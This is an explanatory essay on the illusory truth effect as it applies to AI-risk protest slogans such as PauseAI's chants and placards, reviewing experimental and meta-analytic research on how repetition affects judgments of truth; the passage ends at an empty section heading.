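# Slogans, repetition and the illusory truth effect in AI risk campaigns

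## Short repeated claims in AI risk campaigns

AI risk campaigns are organised public efforts to warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Researchers and writers have published such warnings since the early 2000s. Street protests are more recent. PauseAI, a volunteer network that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, announced its first demonstration in May 2023, according to its *FAQ*. The public mostly encounters these campaigns through short messages, such as chants, placards, book titles and percentages in headlines, and people tend to see or hear the same few repeatedly.

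A slogan is a short, fixed phrase that a campaign repeats so that people remember it and pass it on. If a campaigner repeats a plausible slogan a thousand times, does the audience gain better grounds for believing it, or only familiarity with it?

People tend to rate a repeated statement as truer than a new one, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and in laboratory studies it is usually small to medium. A common explanation is that repetition makes a statement feel easier to process, and people treat this ease, called processing fluency, as a sign of truth. A listener who becomes more confident in this way has learned nothing new about AI. Some critics would call that manipulation, meaning influence that does not respect the listener's reasoning, though accounts differ on what makes influence manipulative. Repetition can also be innocent emphasis,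 which can look identical from the outside. A speaker may repeat a claim to help people notice, remember or understand it, and leave them to judge it for themselves.

### The campaigns in 2026

The protests where campaigners use these slogans have grown from almost nothing. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, recalled two people at the branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at a march past AI companies' London offices on 28 February 2026, and a participant guessed about the same in *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026).

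In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that protesters gathered outside Downing Street days later. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller said. By Miller's account, the message, by then three years old, caught on when people inside the industry started giving it too, which is some reason to doubt that repetition alone had much effect. But this is a campaign director's impression of an extraordinary week, and it cannot separate the effect of new speakers from the effect of saturation coverage.

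Protests continued through the autumn and varied widely in size. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at the rally, which took place outside a technology conference. On 20 October, a nationwide American protest used the slogan "Freeze AI Now". *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), by the public broadcaster KQED, covers the protest at OpenAI's headquarters. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partner groups, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, so the slogan was in use well beyond people who worry mainly about extinction.

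On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters rallied at its San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Two days later, a PauseAI march went from the BBC to Downing Street. Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds of marchers, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about a thousand. Even a thousand is small for a national protest movement, so most people who know the slogans presumably know them from the news.

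### Five kinds of slogan

The illusory truth effect changes how true a statement seems, so it can apply only to slogans that assert something. Some slogans make demands instead, and a demand is neither true nor false.

| Kind | Example | Truth-apt? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual assertion | "AI is not just a tool" | Yes, though "just" is vague |
| Conditional forecast | "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Yes, but nobody can safely test it |
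| Statistic | A 10 per cent chance of extinction | Yes, in two different ways |
| Demand | "Pause AI"; a ban on RSI | No |
| Expression of feeling | "We don't want to die" | Only as a report of a wish |

PauseAI's list of messages includes "AI is not just a tool". Beneath it, PauseAI also claims that AI models are "digital brains", that nobody programmed them in the ordinary sense, and that people can neither predict what the models can do nor properly control them. A listener could accept the point about control and think the talk of brains silly, so agreement with the short message does not show which of these claims the listener accepts.

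The conditional forecast "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "It" is superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The forecast is either true or false, but the only direct way to test it is to build superintelligence. Marchers have since turned it into a rhyming chant. A commenter on *thoughts on the pause ai protest* described starting the chant "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI" at the February march, and others replied that people had come up with the same rhyme independently more than once. The chant combines the forecast with a demand, so someone who joins in to support the demand also asserts the forecast.

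A statistic such as the 10 per cent figure implies both that some researcher holds this estimate and that the chance of extinction is about 10 per cent. A reporter can check the first claim by asking the researcher, but no single outcome could settle the second, since both survival and extinction are compatible with a one-in-ten risk. Repetition could make either claim seem truer, and a reader who becomes surer that the estimate exists may also become surer of the risk without noticing.

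Demands such as "Pause AI" differ from claims because nobody can rate their truth. *Photos* (Malen, 2026) reports chants at the Anthropic protest for a ban on AI, on Anthropic and on "RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. A person can support or oppose such a ban, but the illusory truth effect, as psychologists define it, does not cover support. Still, a demand depends on beliefs, such as that a ban is possible or that the danger is real, and someone who hears the demand daily might come to take those beliefs for granted. That would also be an effect on belief, but a less direct one than a higher truth rating for a sentence on a screen.

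Some slogans are instructions that also imply a claim. A placard in the photographs that accompany Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reads "If You Can't Steer Don't Race". Grammatically, this is a conditional instruction, so it can't be false. But nobody who thought the companies could steer would carry it, and readers understand that.

Expressions of feeling come closest to being immune to the illusory truth effect. The February marchers chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", and the second half is literally true of nearly everyone, so people don't need repetition to believe it. Repetition might still lead a bystander to accept the unstated claim that death from AI is a real possibility.

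Marchers can notice these differences. The February participant liked "Pause AI" and liked the rhyme about dying even better, but felt "kinda conflicted" when a speaker asked whether the crowd was going to stop some bad thing and the crowd was supposed to shout yes. That answer was a prediction, and people don't normally form predictions by shouting them together. The participant accepted that nobody meant the exchange as a forecast and thought organisers should keep using it until someone finds something better. This is one person's account, written for a forum whose members like to score their forecasts, and most marchers would probably mind less.

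### Why campaigns compress

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* explains why PauseAI seeks wide public support. It describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she could not act without public support. If that is the obstacle, the campaign has to reach large numbers of voters, most of whom will give its message a few seconds rather than read an essay.

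Raymond Arnold (2019), in *You Get About Five Words*, argued that the larger the audience, the shorter the message must be. The limit applies to common knowledge, the part of the message that everyone can rely on everyone else having taken in. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day can get through 4.3 million words in a year, answering questions and clearing up confusions as they go. Ten people might read a few books, perhaps 200,000 words. A hundred people will not all have read the same books, so they share only several blog posts, and a thousand people share one. For thousands, Arnold wrote, "You have about five words."

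Arnold opened the essay with a warning that all of its numbers were "made up and/or sketchily sourced", so nobody should treat five as a measurement. In a later self-review, which he summarised under the Effective Altruism Forum version, *You Have About Five Words*, he put his real guess at two to seven words and explained the mechanism, which the essay had mostly left out. People pass ideas on to others who are half listening or have read only the headline, and only what fits in working memory survives. If an author provides no short version, others will make one, and it may distort the original. His example came from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, where nuanced articles about hiring had shrunk to "EA is Talent Constrained", which members then misread. Another reader's list of such four-word versions included "AI will kill us."

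One commenter objected that if thousands of people get five words, 100,000 should get only one, and that millions of people have read the long Harry Potter books because they enjoyed them. Both points are fair objections to the idea that length falls steadily as audiences grow. They are weaker objections to the idea that messages shrink as people pass them on, because Harry Potter's readers had the books themselves, while claims about AI risk mostly reach people third-hand through distracted friends. Arnold's argument is still useful for a weaker claim, that a campaign can either choose its own few words or let strangers choose them. He supported it with a plausible story and one example but no data, and it leaves open whether the words a campaign chooses are good ones.

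PauseAI's *FAQ* shows how a range of estimates can be reduced to one short claim. It reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at between 2 and 97 per cent, with an average of 30, while AI researchers in general give a mean of about 14 per cent and a median of 5. It adds that selection bias may push the safety researchers' figures up and the other researchers' figures down. It then invites the reader to imagine boarding an aircraft whose engineers see a 14 per cent chance of a crash. This comparison omits the caveats and uses only the mean, which is nearly three times the median. The fuller account is in the same paragraph, but readers will repeat the aircraft comparison to their friends.

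### What PauseAI asks of its speakers

PauseAI's *growth strategy* sets three aims for the group's messages: to explain the problem, explain the solution and inspire action. For detail it refers readers to the group's *Communication Strategy*, which survives in a mirrored copy and lists six "Narratives that we push": AI is not just a tool; AI does not need to be sentient to be dangerous; the companies and countries involved are in a race to the bottom; existing harms will get worse; superhuman AI is not inevitable; and international regulation is possible. The group's chants may be mostly demands, but these narratives are all assertions or forecasts that can be true or false, so the illusory truth effect could apply to them.

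The same document tells volunteers to emphasise uncertainty and cite expert surveys. It tells them not to say that AI will take over, or that human-level AI will arrive in a given number of years, because nobody can predict the future. A separate list prohibits rumours and unverified information, because the group needs to keep its credibility. It also prohibits "tactical self-censorship", which means sounding less worried than one is.

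These instructions conflict with the list of narratives. "The harms will only get worse with more powerful AI" is a prediction stated without uncertainty. A volunteer who follows the guidance strictly would also have trouble justifying the rhymed book title, though that chant seems to have come from marchers rather than the organisation. PauseAI probably wants volunteers to express doubt about timing and outcome, but confidence that the danger is serious enough to act on. That position is coherent but difficult to fit on a placard.

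PauseAI's playbook for its spokespeople handles this better, partly because it gives them sentences meant to be spoken. It advises them to begin with what people already see, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service jobs, rather than with science fiction. For timelines, it suggests the line "If they're even half right, we need to act now", which preserves the uncertainty and is still short enough to remember.

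The playbook also contains the sentence "Some repetition is intentional." This refers to its overlap with another internal document, *Core Positions*, which exists because spokespeople need the main arguments to hand without having to look them up. Out of context, the sentence could be mistaken for an admission of a policy of repeating slogans to the public.

Bystanders encounter repetition for more ordinary reasons. At the February march, organisers handed out ready-made placards, and the participant guessed that about half of the placards on display were PauseAI's. Several chants repeated a single phrase, such as "Pull the plug! Pull the plug!" In September, a headline repeated the 10 per cent figure from a researcher's statement, and the figure then came up in interviews at the protest, where Miller told Foot that it was "somewhat optimistic" unless there was a pause.

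## What repetition does to belief, and why

Since 1977, psychologists have measured how encountering a claim a second time affects belief in it, mostly using trivia. Hardly anyone has feelings about how long a giraffe is pregnant, so if a statement about it starts to seem truer, repetition is the likely cause. The cause is harder to isolate with a slogan, because people already have opinions about it and about whoever is chanting it.

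### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran the first experiment in 1977. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, describe how participants judged the truth of plausible statements, some true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some false (the capybara is the largest marsupial, when it is actually a rodent). Participants returned for two more sessions, held two and four weeks after the first according to Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That’s just like, your opinion, man*. Half of the statements in the later sessions were repeats and half were new. Participants rated the repeated statements truer each time they saw them, and ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

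Most researchers now avoid asking people whether a statement is true when they first encounter it. People who have already rated a statement may try to stay consistent, and the question itself can make them more sceptical. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) followed this practice. A journal accepted the study's plan before the main experiment began, so a disappointing result could not have prevented publication.

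To choose their material, the researchers first showed 240 trivia statements to 78 people in Britain. They kept the 64 true and 64 false statements whose average ratings were closest to the middle of a seven-point scale. One of the true statements was that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella, and one of the false ones was that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years. In the exposure phase, a new group of participants read 64 of the statements, half of them true, and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport to make sure they read it. Nobody warned them that half the statements were false.

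Immediately afterwards, participants rated 32 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Half came from the sorting task and half were new. Participants rated another 32 each after a day, a week and a month, and never rated the same statement twice.

The size of the illusory truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. The experimenters rotated the statements so that each set was old for some participants and new for others, which means the difference can't come from some statements sounding truer than others. In the immediate test, old statements averaged 4.80 and new ones 4.12, a difference of 0.68 points. Over the whole study, 85 per cent of the 567 participants rated the old statements higher on average, so the result doesn't depend on a credulous minority.

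### How large the effect is

The most recent estimate comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants, and arrived at an average effect of g = 0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The statistic g expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread:

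g = (average for repeated statements − average for new statements) ÷ standard deviation

A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, covering 51 studies, had estimated an effect of about 0.5 for the same comparison. Ye and colleagues' estimate is lower, probably in part because they applied a correction. Small studies in this field report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The correction estimates what the average effect would be without that skew.

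Suppose that ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. With an effect of 0.37, a statement that would average 4.0 when new would average 4.37 after one earlier encounter. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 64 per cent of ratings for repeated statements would be above the average for new ones, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect. Published differences are of similar size. Henderson and colleagues found an average difference of 0.45 points, with a range from 0.13 to 1.30, across 17 studies that used six- or seven-point scales. So a single repetition typically moves a claim from "no idea" to slightly on the true side, which is too small a shift to turn doubt into belief.

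Effects also vary widely around the average. If Ye and colleagues' variance estimates are right, and the true effects in different studies follow a bell curve, about a fifth of them would be below zero. Some of those are cases where the experimenters marked statements as false when people first saw them, which on average reversed the effect. All the study features that Ye and colleagues coded explained only about 37 per cent of the variation between studies.

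Another problem is that 136 of the 366 effect sizes came without standard deviations, so Ye and colleagues had to fill the gaps with values from other studies. When they tried the lowest and highest values that other studies had reported, the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, which is reassuring. But Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had earlier planned a meta-analysis and abandoned it because so many papers reported too little. They judged that a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature would require strong and questionable assumptions, such as those involved in filling in missing standard deviations.

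Ye and colleagues catalogued 182 studies, and their findings give reason for caution about the published record. Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test, 96 per cent found the illusory truth effect. Even if the effect is real everywhere, studies can find it that often only if nearly all of them are large enough to detect it almost every time, and some had as few as 12 participants. Only 16 per cent of the papers included a preregistered study, meaning one whose researchers publicly committed to a plan in advance. Ye and colleagues rated 139 of the 182 studies as raising some concern about bias, mainly for lack of preregistration, and did not preregister their own review either.

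None of this makes it likely that the effect is an artefact. The month-long British experiment, which had a large sample and a plan fixed in advance, found the effect at every interval. The exact size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

### Which statements gain

Ye and colleagues also compared averages for different kinds of statement and repetition. These averages aren't adjusted for other differences between the studies, so small gaps between them mean little.

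| Kind of statement or repetition | Average effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Claims (opinions, marketing) | 0.47 | 12 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 81 |
| Unverifiable statements | 0.31 | 12 |
| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repeated in paraphrase | 0.63 | 16 |

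Repetition raises belief in headlines less than half as much as belief in trivia, and this difference narrowly held up when Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. They suggest that researchers who use headlines rarely pick ones of uncertain truth, and that the look of a social media post may make readers wary. Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, repetition might raise belief in a headline as much as in trivia when readers can't judge whether the headline is true.

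The claims category, which covers opinions and marketing lines, seems closest to campaign slogans and has the largest estimated effect of the three types. But the estimate is based on only 12 effect sizes, and its confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.73, so it doesn't show whether repetition increases belief in slogans more or less than belief in trivia.

Repetition did not reliably increase belief in true statements more than in false ones. The effect is illusory in the sense that repetition makes both more believable, so it does not help people tell them apart. Exact repetition and paraphrase did not differ reliably either. The figure for paraphrase was higher, but it comes from 16 effect sizes and the difference may well be due to chance. There is no sign that changing the words removes the effect, so a listener who meets the same warning in a chant, an interview and a headline could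 respond much as if the wording had been identical.

The illusory truth effect did not differ reliably between people who read the statements and people who heard them, or between online and in-person participants. Earlier studies that Ye and colleagues cite found the effect in people aged 5 to 80 and at different levels of cognitive ability, and it persisted when experimenters paid for accurate answers.

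In almost every study, each participant rates a mixture of repeated and new statements. Outside the laboratory, people hear a repeated claim and react to it alone. Ye and colleagues found only five effect sizes from designs in which one group rated only repeated statements and another only new ones. The average was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect and also with an effect larger than the overall average. Some of the individual studies had found smaller effects with this design. If the contrast with new statements helps make repeated ones stand out, the usual design overstates the effect of repetition outside the laboratory, but five results are too few to tell whether it does.

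The participants were also unrepresentative of people worldwide. Nearly all of the 99 articles in the meta-analysis report work in Europe or North America, with one from Asia and one from South America. Three quarters of the studies in the 2021 catalogue used trivia, so there is little evidence about beliefs that people care deeply about.

### More repetitions, and the passage of time

Most experiments repeat a statement only once. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed a statement several times before the test, so their estimate of 0.37 is for the effect of one earlier exposure. It doesn't measure the effect of the tenth or hundredth exposure, which is what campaigners want to know.

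Hassan and Barber ran two experiments on how repetition affects belief. Participants saw trivia statements for four seconds each and rated how interesting they were. Some statements appeared once and others many times, in random order. A week later, the participants rated the truth of old and new statements on a six-point scale. All of the statements were true.

| Earlier exposures | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
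|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, 27 exposures raised the average rating by 1.23 points, and one exposure alone would have raised it by 0.62, about half as much. Hassan and Barber concluded that perceived truth grows with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On a logarithmic curve every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 10 exposures to 20 raises the rating as much as going from 500 to 1,000. A logarithm fitted their data better than a straight line did, but they found no reliable differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures, so the ratings could as easily have reached a plateau.

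The samples are small, and many people dropped out. Of the 153 who agreed to take part in the first experiment, 51 remained in the analysis. Those who stayed had spent most of an hour looking at trivia, and Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom may have made the effect larger, since people who pay less attention seem more susceptible. They cite two earlier groups who also found that ratings rose by smaller and smaller steps, up to four repetitions in one case and nine in the other. A third group found no reliable gain after the second of six sessions, which is consistent with a flattening curve when each session is compared only with the one before it.

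Repetition may also backfire when people notice it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated one sentence about microcredit up to seven times. The repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their ratings. People who read trivia in random order have no reason to suspect this.

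The effect of a single exposure fades. In the month-long experiment, the gap between old and new statements was 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. New statements averaged between 4.12 and 4.14 throughout, so the decline came from the old ones. After a month, about four fifths of the effect was gone, but the rest was still statistically reliable.

Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline. The average effect was 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. After adjustment, the only reliable difference was the opposite of a decline, with a smaller effect on the same day than later in the week. The month-long experiment deserves more weight on this point because it compared the same people at four intervals with the same pool of statements, while a meta-analysis compares studies that differ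 in much besides delay.

The two sources of evidence differ, however, on how large the effect is after a week. A single exposure still raised truth ratings by 0.51 and 0.62 points in Hassan and Barber's experiments, even though their scale was shorter, but by only 0.27 points in the British one. Rating how interesting a statement is may leave a stronger memory of it than sorting it by topic, or the results from the two small samples may be high by chance. It is also unknown how long the effect of 20 or 30 exposures lasts. In all the studies they catalogued, Henderson, Westwood and Simons found only 12 tests conducted more than a month after the exposure.

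### Absurd statements and opinions

Researchers long assumed that repetition could make a statement more believable only if its truth was uncertain. They still disagree about whether it does the same for absurd statements. Hassan and Barber, citing Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), give "The earth is a perfect square" as a statement that repetition makes more believable, while Riesthuis and Woods, citing a 2018 study by Pennycook and colleagues, give the same sentence as one that it does not.

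The ends of the rating scale are one reason the effect of repetition is hard to measure. If nearly everybody rates a statement as definitely false, becoming slightly less sure will seldom move anyone's answer to the next point, so the experiment will show no effect even if repetition had some influence. A few careless answers can also look like a small effect when everyone else chooses the lowest rating.

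*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) made the comparison directly, using sets of three statements on the same subject, one true, one plausible but false, and one implausible and false. Each of the 198 participants saw only one statement from a set. Repetition increased the share of "true" answers for all three kinds, with standardised effects of 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. This gives some support to both camps, since implausibility weakened the effect without removing it, and an effect of 0.17 is easy to miss in a small study. Even after repetition, the implausible statements still looked false to nearly everyone.

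Opinions are a different complication, because people can treat the same sentence as fact or as somebody's view. Riesthuis and Woods tested this in three experiments with 552 people in total. They rewrote some factual statements as opinions, for example that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s. In the first experiment, participants read each statement and classified it as fact or opinion by its wording. They then played Tetris for five minutes and rated old and new statements for truth on a seven-point scale.

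Repetition raised the ratings of true statements from 5.09 to 5.25 and of false ones from 3.84 to 4.33. It did not raise the ratings of the opinions, which averaged 3.99 when new and 3.93 when repeated. The second experiment added political opinions, such as that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents to violent crime, and repetition did not raise their ratings either.

In the third experiment, participants sorted the same statements by topic, with no mention of opinions, and the effect returned. Ratings rose from 4.67 to 4.79 for ordinary opinions and from 4.71 to 4.83 for political ones. These increases are small, but the factual statements in that experiment also gained only 0.12 points. The effect seems to have depended on whether people registered the sentence as an opinion when they first read it. This conclusion rests on comparing separate experiments with different participants,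 so it still needs to be tested in a study that randomly assigns people to one task or the other.

Riesthuis and Woods also report that non-political opinions lost credibility with repetition when they counted only those that participants had correctly classified as opinions. Political opinions showed no reliable change. The loss is weaker evidence than it looks because they filtered only the repeated statements, and people may be more likely to call a statement an opinion if they disagree with it. The repeated set would then contain more statements that participants doubted from the start, and would score lower even if repetition had no effect.

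A passer-by can hear some slogans, such as "AI is not just a tool", as either information or the protesters' point of view. These results suggest that the illusory truth effect would apply to someone who hears the slogan as information but might not apply to someone who hears it as a point of view. However, participants in the three experiments didn't see slogans or know who was speaking.

### Why repetition works

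Most psychologists explain the effect by processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. On this account, people find a repeated statement easier to take in but don't realize this is because they have encountered it before, so they treat the ease as a sign that the statement is true. How reasonable this habit is depends on how often familiar statements are true.

If this account is right, anything that makes a statement easier to take in should make it seem truer, even the first time someone encounters it. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when they were printed clearly or spoken by someone easy to understand. But more recently, Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, note that studies varying the visual contrast of the text have had mixed results, while repetition reliably makes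 statements seem truer. Repetition may therefore do more than make a statement easier to take in.

Repetition seems to produce a feeling of ease, which people interpret based on what they have learned about it. The most striking support comes from experiments that reversed the effect. Ye and colleagues report that when participants have learned to associate ease with falsehood, familiar statements seem less true to them. If a little experience can reverse the effect, repetition can't be creating belief directly.

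The fading of the effect over a month also fits the fluency account, because a statement read yesterday is easier to take in than one read last month. The fading counts against a rival explanation, that people forget where they met a statement and come to credit it to a better source. If that were right, the effect should have grown as memory of the experiment faded. But the same data are awkward for one version of the fluency account, in which people discount the feeling of ease when its cause is obvious. The cause is most obvious a few minutes after the first reading, which is when Henderson and colleagues found the largest effect in their month-long study.

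Unkelbach and Rom proposed the referential theory in 2017 to explain what repetition changes in memory. A statement refers to things a person already has some idea of, and these ideas may be closely linked or hardly linked. Riesthuis and Woods illustrate the theory with the statement that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most people connect the highway with roads, but fewer connect it with "longest" or "in the world". Reading the sentence forms those links and rereading it strengthens them. This makes the statement more coherent, and people judge a statement truer when its parts cohere.

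The theory partly overlaps with the fluency account, since a well-connected set of ideas is also easier to process, but it makes more specific predictions about which repetitions should work. Ye and colleagues cite Udry and Barber, who argue that the repetition has to preserve the meaning. A second sentence that mentions the same things but relates them in a conflicting way should seem no truer, however familiar its words are. The theory would also explain why paraphrases work. Absurd statements would gain less from repetition because links that clash with everything else a person knows don't form a coherent whole. Ye and colleagues warn against reading their averages as a test of either theory, since few of the features they could code correspond to what the theories describe.

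The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a more pessimistic explanation, that people believe any idea as they entertain it and have to make an effort to unbelieve it afterwards. *Illusory implications* (2025) contrasts this with the fluency account, on which exposure makes a claim feel easier to process when people judge it, but need not have changed what they believe. If Gilbert is right, a passer-by who reads a placard briefly believes it. On the fluency account, the passer-by may have no belief on the subject until someone asks, and then gives a slightly more favourable answer than they would have without reading the placard.

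The standard experiment can't distinguish between these, because it records only the rating people give when an experimenter asks how true a sentence is. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that measured agreement or belief instead of judgments of truth, so their estimate doesn't show whether anyone would act on a repeated statement or defend it in an argument.

### Whether knowledge protects

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found the illusory truth effect even when participants knew the correct answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes the design of their second experiment, with data from 39 people who marked 176 statements as true or false. According to earlier surveys of general knowledge, most people would know the answer for half of these, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean. They would probably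 not know it for the other half, which included the false statement that Billy the Kid's surname was Garrett.

Fazio and colleagues used the answers to compare two models of how people decide. Both models use three probabilities:

- K, that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge from memory;
- F, that the person relies on ease and so answers "true";
- G, that the person guesses "true" when neither knowledge nor ease has settled the matter.

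In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and turn to ease only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, ease can settle the answer before they search at all. For a false statement, the models give these probabilities of wrongly answering "true":

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

An example with invented values shows where they differ. Suppose people guess "true" half of the time (G = 0.5). Suppose also that ease plays no part in judging new statements (F = 0), but for repeated ones it decides a fifth of the answers that it can affect (F = 0.2).

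| False statement | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people know it is false (K = 0.8) | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| Nobody knows (K = 0) | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The two models make the same predictions when nobody knows the answer. For falsehoods that people could recognise, one predicts that repetition nearly triples the errors, while the other predicts that it barely affects them. The choice between the models makes little difference for a forecast about superintelligence, whose truth nobody can look up or remember. It matters more for the factual claims around such a forecast, such as claims about what present systems can do, which some listeners can check against what they know.

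The 2015 data favoured the fluency-first model, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* argues that the comparison was unfair. In the original knowledge-first model, many different combinations of F and G led to the same predictions, so the data could not determine their values. The model also assumed that people retrieve what they know equally easily for true and false statements. This is doubtful because a true statement resembles the memory that confirms it, while a false one requires people to find the right fact and then notice the conflict. When the knowledge-first model was changed to allow for this difference, it did about as well as the fluency-first model on seven earlier sets of data.

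They then ran two experiments of their own. The first used the implausible falsehoods, which most people can easily recognise as false. Repetition did little to increase belief in them, as the knowledge-first model predicts. That model fitted the answers well, while the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

The second experiment is less convincing. Before each statement, 126 students in Germany read a cue that was either helpful or irrelevant. For example, the helpful cue before a statement about which aircraft has no engine said that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful cues made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but the effect of repetition was no smaller after a helpful cue than after an irrelevant one. If knowledge comes first, bringing it to mind should have made the students rely less on familiarity. The knowledge-first model still fitted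 the data better than the other model, but neither fitted adequately by the usual statistical standard.

A month after that study appeared online, Schmidt and Heck published three experiments that lean towards the fluency-first model instead. They told participants in advance what share of the statements would be true. In the first experiment, the announced share was 30 or 70 per cent, participants were not paid for accuracy, and both models fitted the data. The second experiment offered small rewards for accuracy, and the third offered larger rewards and announced shares of 25 or 75 per cent. The original knowledge-first model failed to fit the data from either of these. The improved version, with separate levels of knowledge for true and false statements, fitted both, but the fluency-first model did clearly better in the third experiment.

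Schmidt and Heck call this cautious support for the 2015 conclusion and do not rule out the improved rival, so the question is still open. The strongest case for knowledge coming first uses glaring falsehoods, while the strongest case against it uses ordinary facts that many people know. Knowledge may therefore block familiarity when it comes to mind at once but not when people have to search their memory for it, though no one has yet tested this directly.

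Their experiments also raised a doubt about F itself. In the third, the best estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.08 among participants who expected a quarter of the statements to be true, and 0.26 among those who expected three quarters. Telling participants what share of the statements is true shouldn't make a sentence easier to read. One explanation is that people trust familiarity more when they expect to hear the truth.

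## When hearing a claim again is evidence for it

It makes sense to trust familiar statements more when most of what one hears is true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defended the habit on these grounds in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. They used the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Goldman did not specify how reliable the process must be, and Reber and Unkelbach required only that it do better than chance.

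Their calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to take in. The chance that a familiar statement is true is then simply the share of true statements among all those a person has encountered. Suppose that share is 90 per cent, and that people call familiar statements true 60 per cent of the time, which is about the rate in one of Unkelbach's experiments. They will judge correctly in 58 per cent of cases:

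0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Anyone who accepted every familiar statement would be right 90 per cent of the time, so on these figures people trust familiarity too little.

Nobody has measured the real share of statements that are true. Reber and Unkelbach thought it was high because speakers mostly say what they believe, and because wrong answers vary. People who give the correct height of the Great Pyramid all give the same figure, while those who get it wrong give many different ones, so listeners should hear the true figure most often. The second reason matters more because it links truth to repetition, whereas the 90 per cent in the calculation applies equally to a statement heard once and one heard fifty times. But the second reason works best for questions with one right answer and many wrong ones. Whether superintelligence would kill everyone is a yes-or-no question, so everyone who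 is wrong about it gives the same answer.

Reber and Unkelbach made an exception for product marketing and political campaigns, where people repeat a statement to persuade. They also found it harder to defend trust in familiar opinions that nobody can check against facts, such as the view that monarchy is a good form of government.

In the published peer review of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, a reviewer made a related defence of fluency, objecting to a draft passage that seemed to treat every inference from ease to truth as a mistake. Statements also feel easy when they are coherent, when they fit what a person knows and when other people agree with them, all of which are reasonable grounds for belief. According to the reviewer, the mistake is to misjudge the source of the ease, for example by taking the effect of a clear typeface for a sign of agreement. A slogan might feel easy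 because many well-informed people have made the same point in their own words, or because one organisation printed all the placards. The feeling could be the same in both cases, but only the first is a good reason to believe the slogan.

### What one more hearing is worth

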